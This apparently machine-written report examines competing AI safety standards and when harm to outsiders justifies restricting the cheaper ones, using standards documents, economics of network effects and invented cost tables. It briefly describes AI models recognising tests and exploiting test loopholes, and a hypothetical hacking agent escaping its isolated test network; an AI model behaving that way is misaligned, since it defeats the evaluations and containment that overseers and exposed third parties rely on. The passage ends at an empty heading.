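# Competing AI safety standards, and when harm to third parties justifies limiting them

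## What AI safety standards are, and when two of them compete

An AI safety standard is a written set of requirements or methods that AI companies apply repeatedly to limit the harm their systems can do. In late 2026, a company that trains large AI models has many to consider, including those published by international and European bodies and by the American and Chinese governments, as well as the largest developers' own policies. When two standards serve the same purpose, a company can often follow the one that costs it less, and people disagree about whether anyone should stop it. Competition between standards may produce better ones, but a weak standard can also hurt people who had no part in choosing it.

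### What counts as a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. They define a standard narrowly, as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, but they also report, from interviews with 50 standards experts, that guidance, benchmarks and technical reports from industry consortia and government institutes often serve the same purpose. A developer deciding how to test a model can take its method from either kind of document, so for a question about choice it is more useful to define a standard broadly, as any written set of requirements or methods for common use, whoever wrote it.

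Complying with a standard is voluntary, unlike complying with a law. World Trade Organization rules make the same distinction between standards and mandatory "technical regulations," as the Jean Monnet Program explains in a course unit on trade.

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The developer applies the policy itself and can rewrite it at any time, whereas no single company can amend an ISO standard.

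ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020), a vocabulary for conformity assessment, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. Someone therefore has to write those requirements before the audit begins.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A customer can write a standard into a contract. Roberts and Ziosi describe sectors where a few dominant buyers demand certificates and thereby change how their suppliers work. They doubt this will happen in AI, because the buyers of general-purpose models come from every sector and no small group of them has comparable influence.

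Such a clause means more if someone has checked the supplier. A company's own statement that it meets a standard is called a declaration. Certification is the same kind of statement from an independent body. In accreditation, an authority attests that the certifying body is itself competent, impartial and consistent. ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

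Private firms certify companies against ISO standards, and national accreditation bodies accredit those firms. ISO does neither, according to its *How to verify an accredited certification*. For example, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that in January 2026 the British accreditation service made the British Standards Institution (BSI) the first body accredited under its scheme to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard from 2025, sets the requirements for certifiers.

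In this report, a verifier is an outside organisation that checks a developer against a standard, whether or not it issues certificates. ISO/IEC calls such an organisation a "third party", which can be confusing because economists and lawyers use that term for an outsider affected by other people's dealings. We use "third party" only in this second sense, for a person affected by a standard who neither chose it nor deals with the company that follows it.

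The law can also give a standard authority. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an early post on AI standardisation, describe two ways this happens. American lawmakers often make a private body's existing standard binding by referring to it. The European Union tends to pass a general law first and then have standards bodies fill in the detail. The European Ombudsman records the Commission's account of the second route, in which the Commission requests a standard, a recognised European body develops it, and the Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

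A standard that has passed through these steps is "harmonised". A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, but may prove compliance another way. The first AI example is the European standard EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, after this year's amendment of the EU's AI Act, the corresponding duties apply from December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products.

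### The main kinds in use

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. It requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. According to ISO's own summary (ISO, 2023), it does not cover the details of particular AI applications. ISO/IEC (2023) stated in the final draft that the document also avoids specific guidance on management processes, leaving each organisation to combine other frameworks with its own experience. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google Cloud all hold certificates. As CEPA points out, a certificate confirms that Anthropic has a process for managing the risk that people misuse Claude, but does not guarantee that nobody can.

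The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, is voluntary and has no official certificate. The 2023 version divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage), and its users decide how much risk is acceptable.

EN 18286, the new European standard, also concerns management, but its drafters followed Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists governance, control over a system's life cycle and documentation among the standard's subjects. EN 18286 partly overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001. Slides by BSI (2026) compare the two and leave a blank under ISO/IEC 42001 where Article 17 calls for a strategy for legal compliance. BSI sells certification, so it gains when companies need more of it, but CEPA agrees that the two standards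 are not interchangeable.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is written for model developers, and its legal effect depends on the AI Act. Under the code, developers write a Safety and Security Framework and, among other things, name who holds each of four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. Developers must also give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

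Company safety frameworks use capability thresholds. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and commits to certain safeguards once a model has it.

China issues both mandatory and recommended national standards. GB 45438, a mandatory standard from 2025, specifies how providers must label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. American state laws also impose requirements, though they are not standards. For example, California's frontier AI act, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a safety framework and follow it.

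### Where company frameworks and international standards part ways

The most careful comparison so far, Oxford's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), sets the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta against ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. It also draws on medical-device and product-safety documents. It largely leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, so its findings do not carry over to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which most of these companies hold.

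The two families differ first in how they identify risks. The international standards prescribe a procedure for finding them, which includes examining sources of harm, affected groups and the limits of present knowledge. The frameworks mostly started from a fixed list of risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework included a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm that builds up slowly, or that nobody yet knows how to measure, could fail that test even if it became very large.

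The international standards and the AI frameworks also differ on how much risk is acceptable. The international standards define risk as a combination of a harm's severity and its likelihood, and some industries set a numerical limit. In aviation, the limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The AI frameworks used descriptions of capability instead, and Ziosi and colleagues found little explanation of why thresholds were set where they were or what likelihood of harm they represented. They also could not tell whether the same tier meant the same level of risk in two different domains. If neither of two competing frameworks specifies an acceptable level of risk, an outsider cannot easily tell which is stricter, and a developer can move to the laxer one without anyone being able to prove it.

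The frameworks also included some measures that the general standards rarely contain. Several provided for incident reports, stress tests by outsiders, or a quick first check that triggers a deeper one. Meta's framework tied its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. ISO 31000 has nothing so concrete because it is meant for any organisation facing any risk.

The memo compares published texts and acknowledges that companies may do more internally than they disclose. Several of its authors work for standards organisations, which may have inclined them to see harmonisation as the remedy. But the gaps they list are specific enough to check against the documents, and the comparison is fairly critical of both sides.

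### What it means for two standards to compete

Two standards compete for a given purpose when a developer can satisfy one instead of the other. Suppose a hospital will buy from any AI supplier that either holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or can document that it follows the NIST framework. The two compete for that sale, but if the hospital demands both, they are complementary. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 seem to be becoming complementary. CEPA expects companies to adopt both, ISO/IEC 42001 as a commercial credential recognised worldwide and EN 18286 for its legal effect in Europe. Large firms can manage the work of meeting both, but a small vendor that can afford only one audit may still have to choose, so otherwise complementary standards can compete for its budget.

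Standards can also be layered, with one supplying what another leaves open. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards, which set out rules and processes, from specifications, which give detailed technical requirements. A standard might tell a developer to evaluate its models, and a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons might serve as the evaluation. The standard and the benchmark do not compete, but two benchmarks that could serve as the same evaluation do. ISO/IEC 42001 and a company's safety framework are mostly layered in this way, since certification requires a way of treating risk and the framework can describe one.

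Two standards can compete under this definition even if one contains the other. A developer that follows a strict standard will often satisfy a lax one too, but the reverse does not hold. They compete because a developer can choose to follow only the lax one.

Competition takes place at three levels, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Standards compete as texts when a developer chooses which document to follow. Speed matters in this competition. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, while consortia and government institutes work faster and closer to developers. Roberts and Ziosi report that their interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options, and warn of forum shopping, the search for the body expected to be most lenient.

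Verifiers can compete when a developer chooses who checks its compliance with a given standard. Many private firms can certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and they may differ in price, skill and strictness while issuing certificates that look the same.

Standards can also compete between jurisdictions, with governments as the rivals. CEPA contrasts the EU's binding law with Britain's reliance on existing regulators and Singapore's preference for voluntary testing. A developer can exploit such differences only if it can move the regulated activity. It can move a test laboratory abroad, but if it wants European customers, it has to meet European rules wherever its offices are. Sometimes the rules conflict directly. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that a fairness standard built on an American rule of thumb for hiring would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom.

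### Two rules for isolating an agent

In a hypothetical case, a developer has built an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on a computer. The developer wants to know how well the agent can break into other machines, so it builds a practice network and lets the agent attack it. Two standards exist for keeping the agent inside that network. Under the filter rule, the test machines stay connected to the internet, and software blocks all traffic except to approved addresses. Under the gap rule, the machines have no outside connection, staff copy in every tool beforehand, and a verifier tries to break out before each round of tests. Neither rule has a legal advantage, and customers accept both.

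Suppose an escape would cost the developer $50 million in lost work and reputation and cost outsiders $500 million in damaged systems, and nobody can make the developer repay the outsiders. The other figures are also invented.

| Per year, in $ million | Filter rule | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the rule | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of an escape | 2% | 0.2% |
| Developer's expected loss from escapes | 1 | 0.1 |
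| Outsiders' expected loss from escapes | 10 | 1 |
| Total for the developer | 2 | 5.1 |
| Total for everyone | 12 | 6.1 |

The developer saves $3.1 million a year with the filter rule, and outsiders lose $9 million by its choice. Nobody has to be careless or dishonest for this to happen. Write Δc for the extra cost of the strict rule, Δp for the reduction in the chance of an escape, h for the developer's own loss and H for the outsiders' loss. The developer's interest and everyone's interest point in opposite directions whenever

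Δp × h < Δc < Δp × (h + H).

In the example, that is 0.9 < 4 < 9.9. The result depends on H, the losses an escape would cause outsiders. If H were less than about $172 million, the filter rule would be better even with those losses counted, and forcing the gap rule on the developer would waste money. Anyone objecting to the filter rule therefore needs some evidence about H and Δp, and the developer probably holds most of it.

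Several people might still object to the filter rule. A customer who dislikes it can buy elsewhere. A competing developer that already pays to follow the gap rule would like the filter rule banned, and so would the verifier who earns fees from break-out tests. Both may be right about the danger, but both would also profit from the ban. A clinic might object because its patient records are on a server the agent could reach. It bought nothing from the developer, had no say in either rule, and may not know the test is taking place. Does its exposure give it, or a government acting on its behalf, the right to rule out the cheaper standard? If so, how large and how certain must the harm be?

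## The argument for letting standards compete

A developer that follows the filter rule could give the clinic this answer. Nobody has shown which rule isolates agents better, the only way to find out is to try both, and a ban on the cheaper rule would end the trial before anyone had learned from it. Much the same can be said for AI safety standards in general. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows which safety standard is best.
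2. Running several standards produces knowledge that a single one would not.
3. The companies and customers who adopt standards can tell better from worse, and have reason to prefer the better.
4. Worse standards therefore lose ground.

If all this is true, anyone who blocks a rival standard destroys information that everyone could have used, the clinic included.

The reasoning goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who pointed out in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002) that nobody would hold a contest if they already knew the winner. In his account, competition is useful because it uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Prices direct people to what others want, and disappointed expectations make them change their plans. A safety standard has no price that reflects how much harm it prevents, so the argument needs something else to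 guide people's choices and lead them to revise their plans.

### Nobody yet knows which standard is best

The EU's experience supports this premise. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025, *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*) recounts that European officials spent over a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve a single use. Then ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models. Mueller and Yoo similarly criticize legal thresholds based on the computation used in training, since newer techniques can improve a model without additional training computation.

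Bronwyn Howell (2024), in *Competition in AI Regulation*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes that early convergence on one global set of AI rules would be the worst possible outcome, because a mistake in those rules would constrain the whole industry for the foreseeable future. She also worries that powerful governments will use coercion to shut down rival arrangements, leaving a poor one in place. Her main evidence is broadband, where she blames Europe's stricter access rules for less and later investment in new fixed lines than in the United States. This comparison covers only two economies, which differ in many other ways, and it concerns investment rather than safety, but her point about early mistakes doesn't depend on it.

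Even if nobody knows which safety standard is best, a critic can object that we know some are bad. A framework that sets no limit on how much risk a company will accept is missing something, whatever the ideal limit is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

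Waiting is also risky. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed to serious harm. Howell's post is almost entirely about the danger of acting too early.

Howell's side can fairly reply that the argument only ever covered standards whose relative merits are unknown. By Hayek's reasoning, we lose no knowledge by removing a standard that everyone knows is bad. Howell accepts that one set of rules may prove best as the industry matures, and could then become law. But this reply means accepting that some standards may be ruled out, and the dispute is then over who decides that a standard has failed, and on what evidence.

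### What several standards can teach

American lawyers often defend parallel experiments by comparing states to laboratories, an image from Justice Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required ice makers to hold a licence, which a state commission could refuse if existing plants already met the public's needs. Ernest Liebmann started building a plant without one, and a licensed competitor sued to stop him. The Supreme Court sided with Liebmann. Brandeis disagreed, writing that a single state may try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

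Giberson (2012), on the blog *Knowledge Problem*, pointed out that Oklahoma's experiment consisted of denying private businesses the right to experiment. Similarly, a state that imposes one standard on every AI developer adds to the variety of standards among states but ends it among the developers it regulates. Brandeis's image therefore supports competition between jurisdictions, but may count against competition between standards within a jurisdiction.

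The company frameworks better show what can be learned from variety. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, but Anthropic scored 75%. A company that calls such a post impractical now has to explain why a competitor could create one. Nobody could have made this comparison if all twelve had copied a single text. The comparison is limited, though, because the scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how well that commitment prevents harm.

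Someone also has to record, compare and publish the results of experiments, and whoever pays for that work gets only a small part of the benefit. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, raise this problem against Brandeis's image of states as laboratories. They argue that American states lack the resources and often the incentive to experiment, and that networks of interest groups, activists and funders do most of the work of experimenting. The comparison of frameworks fits their account, since it came from SaferAI, an outside organisation, rather than from companies choosing among standards.

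The number of AI standards has grown much faster than knowledge of which ones work. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by the Alan Turing Institute. Schiff reports redundant standards, confused organisations and superficial compliance. He argues that it is hard to find out which standards reduce bias or prevent harm, because most are voluntary and companies rarely face a penalty for ignoring them. If he is right, we could learn more from a proper comparison of two standards than from having hundreds that no one has compared.

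The figure of 517 overstates the competition, however. The database lists some versions of the same standard separately, and many entries don't compete because they cover unrelated subjects, such as speech recognition and vehicle safety. Schiff cites an earlier study that found more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop, and he accepts that some variety helps when sectors have different needs. His complaint is more convincing where standards overlap. The engineering association IEEE has more than a dozen projects in its 7000 series, on subjects including bias, transparency and well-being, and Schiff says it offers no tool for choosing between them. Each standard also refers to others, which refer to still more, and he suspects that many organisations never follow the whole chain.

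Someone who favours competition could answer that this calls for better records rather than fewer standards. I think that is mostly right, but a single standard can also leave room for experiments. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge in a note that regulators can grant companies waivers to depart from a required method. If a company with a waiver had to publish its results, a single standard might produce much of the same knowledge as competing standards would.

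Hayek admitted that we cannot test how well competition discovers things in the cases that matter, because the tester would already have to know everything there was to discover. He relied instead on the general record of societies that use competition, which is weak evidence about something as specific as isolating an agent. Witt (2013) replied to Hayek in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* that innovation has unpredictable consequences, so its benefit to the common good is ambiguous. For example, we might learn a great deal from a new safety standard because it failed badly.

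### Can adopters tell, and do they care?

Competition favours better standards only if adopters can recognise them and have a motive to choose them. Mueller and Yoo believe that voluntary adoption allows a more "meritocratic selection" than government mandates do. Private standards spread only if they benefit the people who implement them, and those people have practical experience that regulators lack.

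Mueller and Yoo point to three pressures that may motivate companies to adopt voluntary standards. Governments may impose harsher rules if voluntary ones fail. Existing law on discrimination, negligence and defective products already applies to AI, and following a widely accepted standard can help a company show that it took reasonable care. The public may also turn against a company that picks a weak standard over a more legitimate one. Mueller and Yoo concede, however, that a standard against algorithmic bias may cost a company money without any immediate return, and that the features that attract companies to a standard may not serve the public.

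Nobody can yet measure safety very well. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when the system will attempt it, and that developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions the system has in real use. Suppose standard A's models pass 95% of their safety tests and standard B's pass 90%. A might be safer, its tests might be easier, or its models might be better at recognising when they are being tested.

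The wording of company frameworks makes comparison even harder. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some commitments had also weakened over time. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has sensibly revised a commitment or backed away from it.

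Mueller and Yoo's own case against regulation makes this problem worse for them. They reject rules that specify only a required outcome, partly because they consider AI's risks too complex for simple measures. But if a regulator can't measure whether an outcome is safe, a hospital's purchasing department probably can't either. Developers do know far more than regulators, as Mueller and Yoo could reply, but developers also pay for stricter standards, and their customers don't share their knowledge.

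Schiff expects adopters to follow the simplest standard, the most popular or the most legally binding, and warns that such shortcuts favour "ease rather than quality". He relies on earlier literature and examples for the claim that too many options paralyse organisations; his own count of standards doesn't show how companies choose among them. I would treat this as a plausible guess rather than a finding, though it is what we should expect when buyers can see a standard's cost but not its quality.

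Better measurement would improve a developer's ability to choose a good standard but do little to strengthen its motive for doing so. The developer in the isolation example knew every figure in the table and still chose the filter rule, because outsiders bore most of the loss. Mueller and Yoo's three pressures strengthen the motive by increasing *h*, the developer's own loss from an escape. If *h* rises far enough, the developer will prefer the gap rule even if the filter rule is still allowed. In the example, *h* would have to rise from $50 million to more than about $222 million.

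### Do worse standards lose ground?

Mueller and Yoo offer two cases in which the better technology won. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi, which had greater range and speed, took that market. Bluetooth became common in headsets and keyboards instead. In the 1980s, many governments backed OSI, a set of network standards that ISO had planned in advance. OSI proved too complicated and lost to the internet protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which wanted to see working software before it approved a standard.

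Both are good evidence against letting a committee choose early. They are weaker evidence about safety, because users notice a slow connection the same day and can blame the technology, while a weak safety standard may go years without a visible failure. When a failure does come, investigators have to connect it to the standard before anyone has a reason to abandon it. Users of a network standard also gain when others join them, which can help a good standard win sooner or lock in a bad one.

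Frequent small failures could make up for this, if developers reported them. Older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that frontier AI can do the same, because some possible harms, such as those from an AI-enabled biological weapon, would be irreversible or global. Competition could still eliminate the standard that allowed such a harm, but only after people had suffered it.

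### Is a single standards body easier to capture?

Some people defend competing standards even if they doubt that competition will find the best one. They worry about capture, where a group with a private interest gains control of the rules. If only one body writes the standard, a company that controls that body also controls everyone's obligations. It could add requirements that it already meets and smaller competitors can't afford. If there are several bodies, those competitors can switch to another body's standard.

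In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew frustrated with the IETF, because of its slowness rather than capture, and founded the World Wide Web Consortium, which went on to standardise much of the web. Mueller and Yoo argue that the possibility of such departures keeps standards bodies responsive. They add that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things, so AI companies can check one another rather than act as a single bloc.

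But the right to leave is most useful to those whose participation a standards body needs. A company can move its engineers to another body and adopt that body's standard instead, while the clinic has no engineers to move and does not adopt the standard in the first place. Mueller and Yoo recognise that companies might gather in a lenient body for this reason, though they expect public backlash and the threat of regulation to discourage it.

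More standards bodies may even make industry capture easier. Large companies employ specialists who follow every proposal, while civil society groups struggle to find the time for one committee. If five committees replace one, the companies can send people to all five, but a small charity has to choose which to attend. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, a remedy that works inside a single body. Otherwise, they note, if civil society made up only 15% of the participants, a standard could pass with nearly all of that group opposed.

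I find the capture argument persuasive when one company wants to use a standard against its competitors. I find it much less persuasive when the whole industry wants to spend less on protecting outsiders, because having several standards bodies doesn't help if the industry has captured them all.

### An office assistant and a misuse safeguard

Two invented cases show why it matters who bears the errors. In the first, companies sell an AI assistant that extracts dates and payment terms from contracts. A general accuracy standard requires the supplier to test the assistant on a general set of documents, while a tailored standard requires testing on contracts like the buyer's. Suppose assistants built to the general standard get 5% of contracts wrong, and those built to the tailored standard get 3% wrong.

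A buyer can run both assistants on 2,000 old contracts for which it already knows the answers. It should find about 100 errors from one and 60 from the other. If the two were equally accurate, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 trials. The buyer loses money on each missed payment date, so it has good reason to act on the result and pay somewhat more for the better standard. Small firms may not run such a test, but they can read reviews by firms that did. The argument for competition works quite well in this case. A regulator who banned the general standard might only take a cheap product away from people who don't need the extra accuracy.

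In the second case, the standards cover misuse safeguards, the measures that stop people from using a model to cause harm. A light standard requires the developer to block requests that match a list of known attacks. A strict one also requires the developer to monitor users and have outside testers spend several weeks trying to get past the safeguards. Suppose the chance that someone uses a given developer's model for a grave attack is 2% a year under the light standard and 1% under the strict one.

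If we start with no idea which standard is better and watch one developer for five years without an attack, our confidence that it follows the better standard should rise from 50% to only about 51%. The chance of such a clean record is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, under the light standard and 0.99⁵, or about 95%, under the strict one. Even if ten developers used the light standard for five years, there would be a 36% chance that none of them had an attack, assuming the risks are independent.

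Outside testers can narrow this gap in knowledge by measuring how long it takes them to defeat each set of safeguards. The results are useful evidence, although a real attacker may try something the testers didn't. Customers would still have little reason to choose the strict standard, because they notice its higher price, its delays and the legitimate requests it refuses, while the people it protects from attack are mostly strangers to them. Developers would therefore learn a lot from competition about how much inconvenience customers will tolerate, but very little about how many attacks their safeguards had prevented.

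Brandeis's laboratory was supposed to work "without risk to the rest of the country". The contract assistant comes fairly close to meeting that condition, though a missed payment can also hurt a supplier. The misuse safeguard doesn't meet it, because the victims of an attack may live anywhere. It is less clear whether that is enough to stop the trial. In *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, Gerken and Dawson observe that American states constantly affect one another's residents. Vermont, for example, required labels on genetically modified food from producers with no facilities there. Gerken and Dawson regard such spillovers as an essential part of democracy. Someone who wants to ban the light standard therefore has to show more than that it affects outsiders.

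## Network effects: why standards converge, split or get stuck

A firm buying the contract assistant could judge the two accuracy standards on their merits, because it didn't matter to the firm which one others used. Many other standards have network effects, meaning that each adopter gains when others adopt the same standard. Even a telephone with excellent sound is useless for calling friends whose network it can't reach. Network effects give a company a reason to follow a standard it considers second best, so the winning standard may not be the one that most adopters would have picked on merit.

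Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe several sources of such gains. Telephone users benefit directly from each new subscriber. Computer owners benefit indirectly, because a machine with more owners attracts more software. Car owners benefit when a model is common enough that many mechanics know how to service it, and foreign carmakers at first sold less because buyers knew that few garages could service their models. ISO/IEC 42001 certification probably becomes more useful in a similar way, because as more companies seek it, more auditors learn how to assess them and more purchasing departments recognise the certificate.

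### How expectations choose a winner

Buyers often commit to a product before they know how many others will use it. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is the product's value to that buyer if nobody else uses it and v(y) is the value added by an expected network of y users. Each additional expected user adds less value than the one before. Firms then decide how much to sell, and prices fall as total sales rise. In equilibrium, each network is as large as buyers expected.

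If the firms' products are compatible, all users belong to one network, and the model has a single equilibrium in which the firms sell equal amounts. There may be several equilibria if the products are incompatible. Suppose two firms have no costs, the most eager buyer would pay 108 for either product used alone, one more buyer enters each time the price falls by 1, and v(y) = 15√y.

| | Incompatible, buyers expect firm 1 to win | Incompatible, buyers expect a tie | Compatible (rounded) |
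|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's sales | 144 | 81 | 110 |
| Firm 2's sales | 0 | 81 | 110 |
| Price | 144 | 81 | 110 |
| Firm 1's profit | 20,736 | 6,561 | 12,154 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0 | 6,561 | 12,154 |
| Buyers' net gain | 10,368 | 13,122 | 24,308 |
| Total gain | 31,104 | 26,244 | 48,615 |

If buyers expect firm 1 to win, its network adds 15 × √144 = 180 to what each of them will pay, and it can charge 108 + 180 − 144 = 144. Nobody expects firm 2 to have any users, so the most it could charge is 108 − 144 = −36, and it sells nothing, as buyers expected. If they had expected a tie instead, that would have come true too, with the same products. A market "tips" when adopters move to one standard, each joining because the others are likely to. Katz and Shapiro suggest that IBM's reputation as a market leader may explain how quickly it came to dominate personal computers.

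If Firm 1 expected to win, it would resist compatibility because its profit would fall from 20,736 to 12,154, even though the total gain would rise by more than half. Katz and Shapiro find this pattern more generally. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would increase the total gain, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when its costs exceed its benefits.

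The sponsors of a standard therefore have to decide what kind of competition they want. In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) distinguish a battle to establish a standard from ordinary competition between firms that share one. In some industries all the firms prefer the same kind, and in others they disagree. In the example, two firms that expected a tie would both want a shared standard, while a firm that expected to win would prefer a battle. In their survey of work on lock-in, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and favour "thoughtfully pro-compatibility public policy". Katz and Shapiro (1985) were more cautious and declined to draw policy conclusions from a single-period model.

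### Ten developers and a better standard

A new safety standard usually competes with an older one that already has followers, called its installed base. Suppose ten developers all follow standard A, and each gains 1 for every other developer that follows the same standard. A developer that follows A alone gets 4, and one that follows a new standard, B, alone gets 7. With everyone on A, each developer gets 4 + 9 = 13. With everyone on B, each would get 7 + 9 = 16, so all ten would be better off. But a developer that switched to B alone would get only 7.

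| Developers already on B | One more developer gets, by staying on A | By moving to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 7 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 9 | 4 | 16 |

Once four have moved, the rest gain by following. The difficulty is getting to four.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry can't be trapped like this if all the firms have the same preferences and know it. In the example, suppose the developers decide in turn. If the first nine have moved to B, the tenth will join them, because 16 is better than 4. The ninth can foresee this and will join too if the first eight have moved. By the same reasoning, the first can move safely, knowing that everyone will follow.

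The industry can get stuck when developers have incomplete information about each other's preferences, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Suppose the first developer isn't sure that the others like B. It gets 13 if it stays on A, 16 if it moves to B and all the others follow, and 7 if it moves and none does. If q is the chance that they follow, moving is better only when 16q + 7(1 − q) > 13, or when q is more than two-thirds. All ten developers could therefore prefer B and still stay on A if each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the others will follow.

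Moving also takes time. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner show that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the losses when a transition has to be gradual. Suppose the payoffs in the example are monthly, one developer moves in each of the first four months, and the other six follow in the fifth. Compared with staying at 13 a month, the first mover loses 6, 5, 4 and then 3, or 18 in total. The second loses 13, and none of the others loses more than 10. So each developer would like B to win but would prefer that another move first.

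A group can solve this by moving together. If eight developers sign a pact, each gets 14 even if the other two never move. A pact of four is riskier, because its members get only 10 until the others follow. Standards committees try to reach this kind of agreement before anyone has made an irrevocable choice. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares it with leadership by one firm that commits itself and hopes the rest will follow. Both can work in the example, but a leader has to be fairly confident that others will follow.

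Farrell and Saloner's 1986 paper also describes the opposite failure, "excess momentum", in which newcomers adopt a new standard too readily because they ignore the effect on users of the old one. Suppose the ten developers can no longer leave A, and five new developers arrive. If the newcomers all join A, each gets 4 + 10 + 4 = 18. If B is now worth 16 by itself, each gets 16 + 4 = 20 when all five adopt it, so they choose B. The newcomers gain 10 in total, but each of the ten older developers misses out on the 5 it would have gained if they had joined A, a total of 50.

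The developers left on A may ask a government to block B. Their loss is real, but it is an ordinary risk of choosing a standard that later loses popularity, and a rule against such losses would protect whichever standard came first. The sponsor of A might instead cut its price temporarily, which Farrell and Saloner show can keep a rival out permanently. The sponsor of B might announce B before it is ready, so that newcomers wait for it. Either tactic can help or harm the industry as a whole.

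### When two standards are better than one

So far all the developers have wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that five of them value A at 14 and B at 2, because A suits their products, and the other five have the opposite values. If each group follows the standard it prefers, every developer gets 14 + 4 = 18, and the total is 180. If all ten follow A, five get 23 and five get only 11, for a total of 170. The larger network adds 50, but the five developers who prefer B lose 12 each, or 60 in total, by using a standard that doesn't suit them.

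In this case, a single standard wouldn't last without a rule to enforce it, because a developer that preferred B would get 14 by switching to B on its own and only 11 by staying. But splitting isn't always best for developers as a group. Let d be how much more a developer's preferred standard is worth to it than the other one. Splitting gives a higher total only when d is more than 10, but developers start leaving when d is more than 9. When d is between 9 and 10, they split even though one standard would give a higher total.

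An adapter can be better than either outcome. In Katz and Shapiro's model, an adapter lets one firm make its product work with another's network without waiting for the whole industry to agree. If a conversion table let all ten developers use one another's results while keeping their preferred standards, each would get 14 + 9 = 23, for a total of 230. The table would be worth having if it cost less than 50. Katz and Shapiro note that a firm with a large network may spend money to block an adapter, for example by going to court.

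After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, American retailers such as Gap wrote a common set of factory safety standards into their supply contracts and paid for inspections. H&M and other European retailers created a separate accord with outside arbitration and union representatives on its board, as Clark and Hadfield (2020) describe in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The two groups preferred different ways of enforcing safety, so a single agreement would have required at least one of them to compromise. Even with separate agreements, a factory supplying both groups would have saved work if each had accepted the other's inspection reports.

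### The typewriter dispute

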